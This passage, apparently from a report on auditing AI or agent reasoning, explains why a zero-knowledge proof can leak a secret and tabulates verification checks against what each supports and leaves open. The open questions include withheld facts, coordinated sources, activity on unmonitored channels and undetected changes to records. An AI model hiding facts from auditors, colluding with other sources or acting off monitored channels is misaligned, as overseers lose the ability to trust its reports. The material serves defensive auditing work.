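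A zero-knowledge proof hides only what can't be inferred from its conclusion, so it would not protect B's secret for long in this case. An auditor who knows the state of the camera's clock and learns that the footage is a replay can work out the state of the recorder's clock.

### What the auditor may claim

The claims in the table assume that each check turned out well.

| Check | What the auditor may claim | What remains open |
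|---|---|---|
| A technician inspects every clock named in the rule | These pieces are true | Whether other pieces matter |
| A fresh reasoner gets the same answer, and it changes correctly when a report is reversed | The conclusion follows from the pieces and the rule | Whether the pieces and the rule are right |
| The search recovers 14 of 20 planted facts | The search finds roughly 46 to 88% of facts planted in this way | How many withheld facts it finds |
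| Several copies of one model agree | The model gives this answer consistently | Whether the answer is true |
| Sources with separate origins agree, and their errors rarely coincided in tests | The report is more reliable than any one source | Whether the sources coordinated this time |
| Almost all sampled messages lead back to known agents | The records cover most activity on this channel | Other channels, and undetected changes to the records |
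| The holder gives a zero-knowledge proof from signed answers | Signed answers support the conclusion, if the signer is honest | Whether the answers are correct, and whether other facts would reverse the conclusion |
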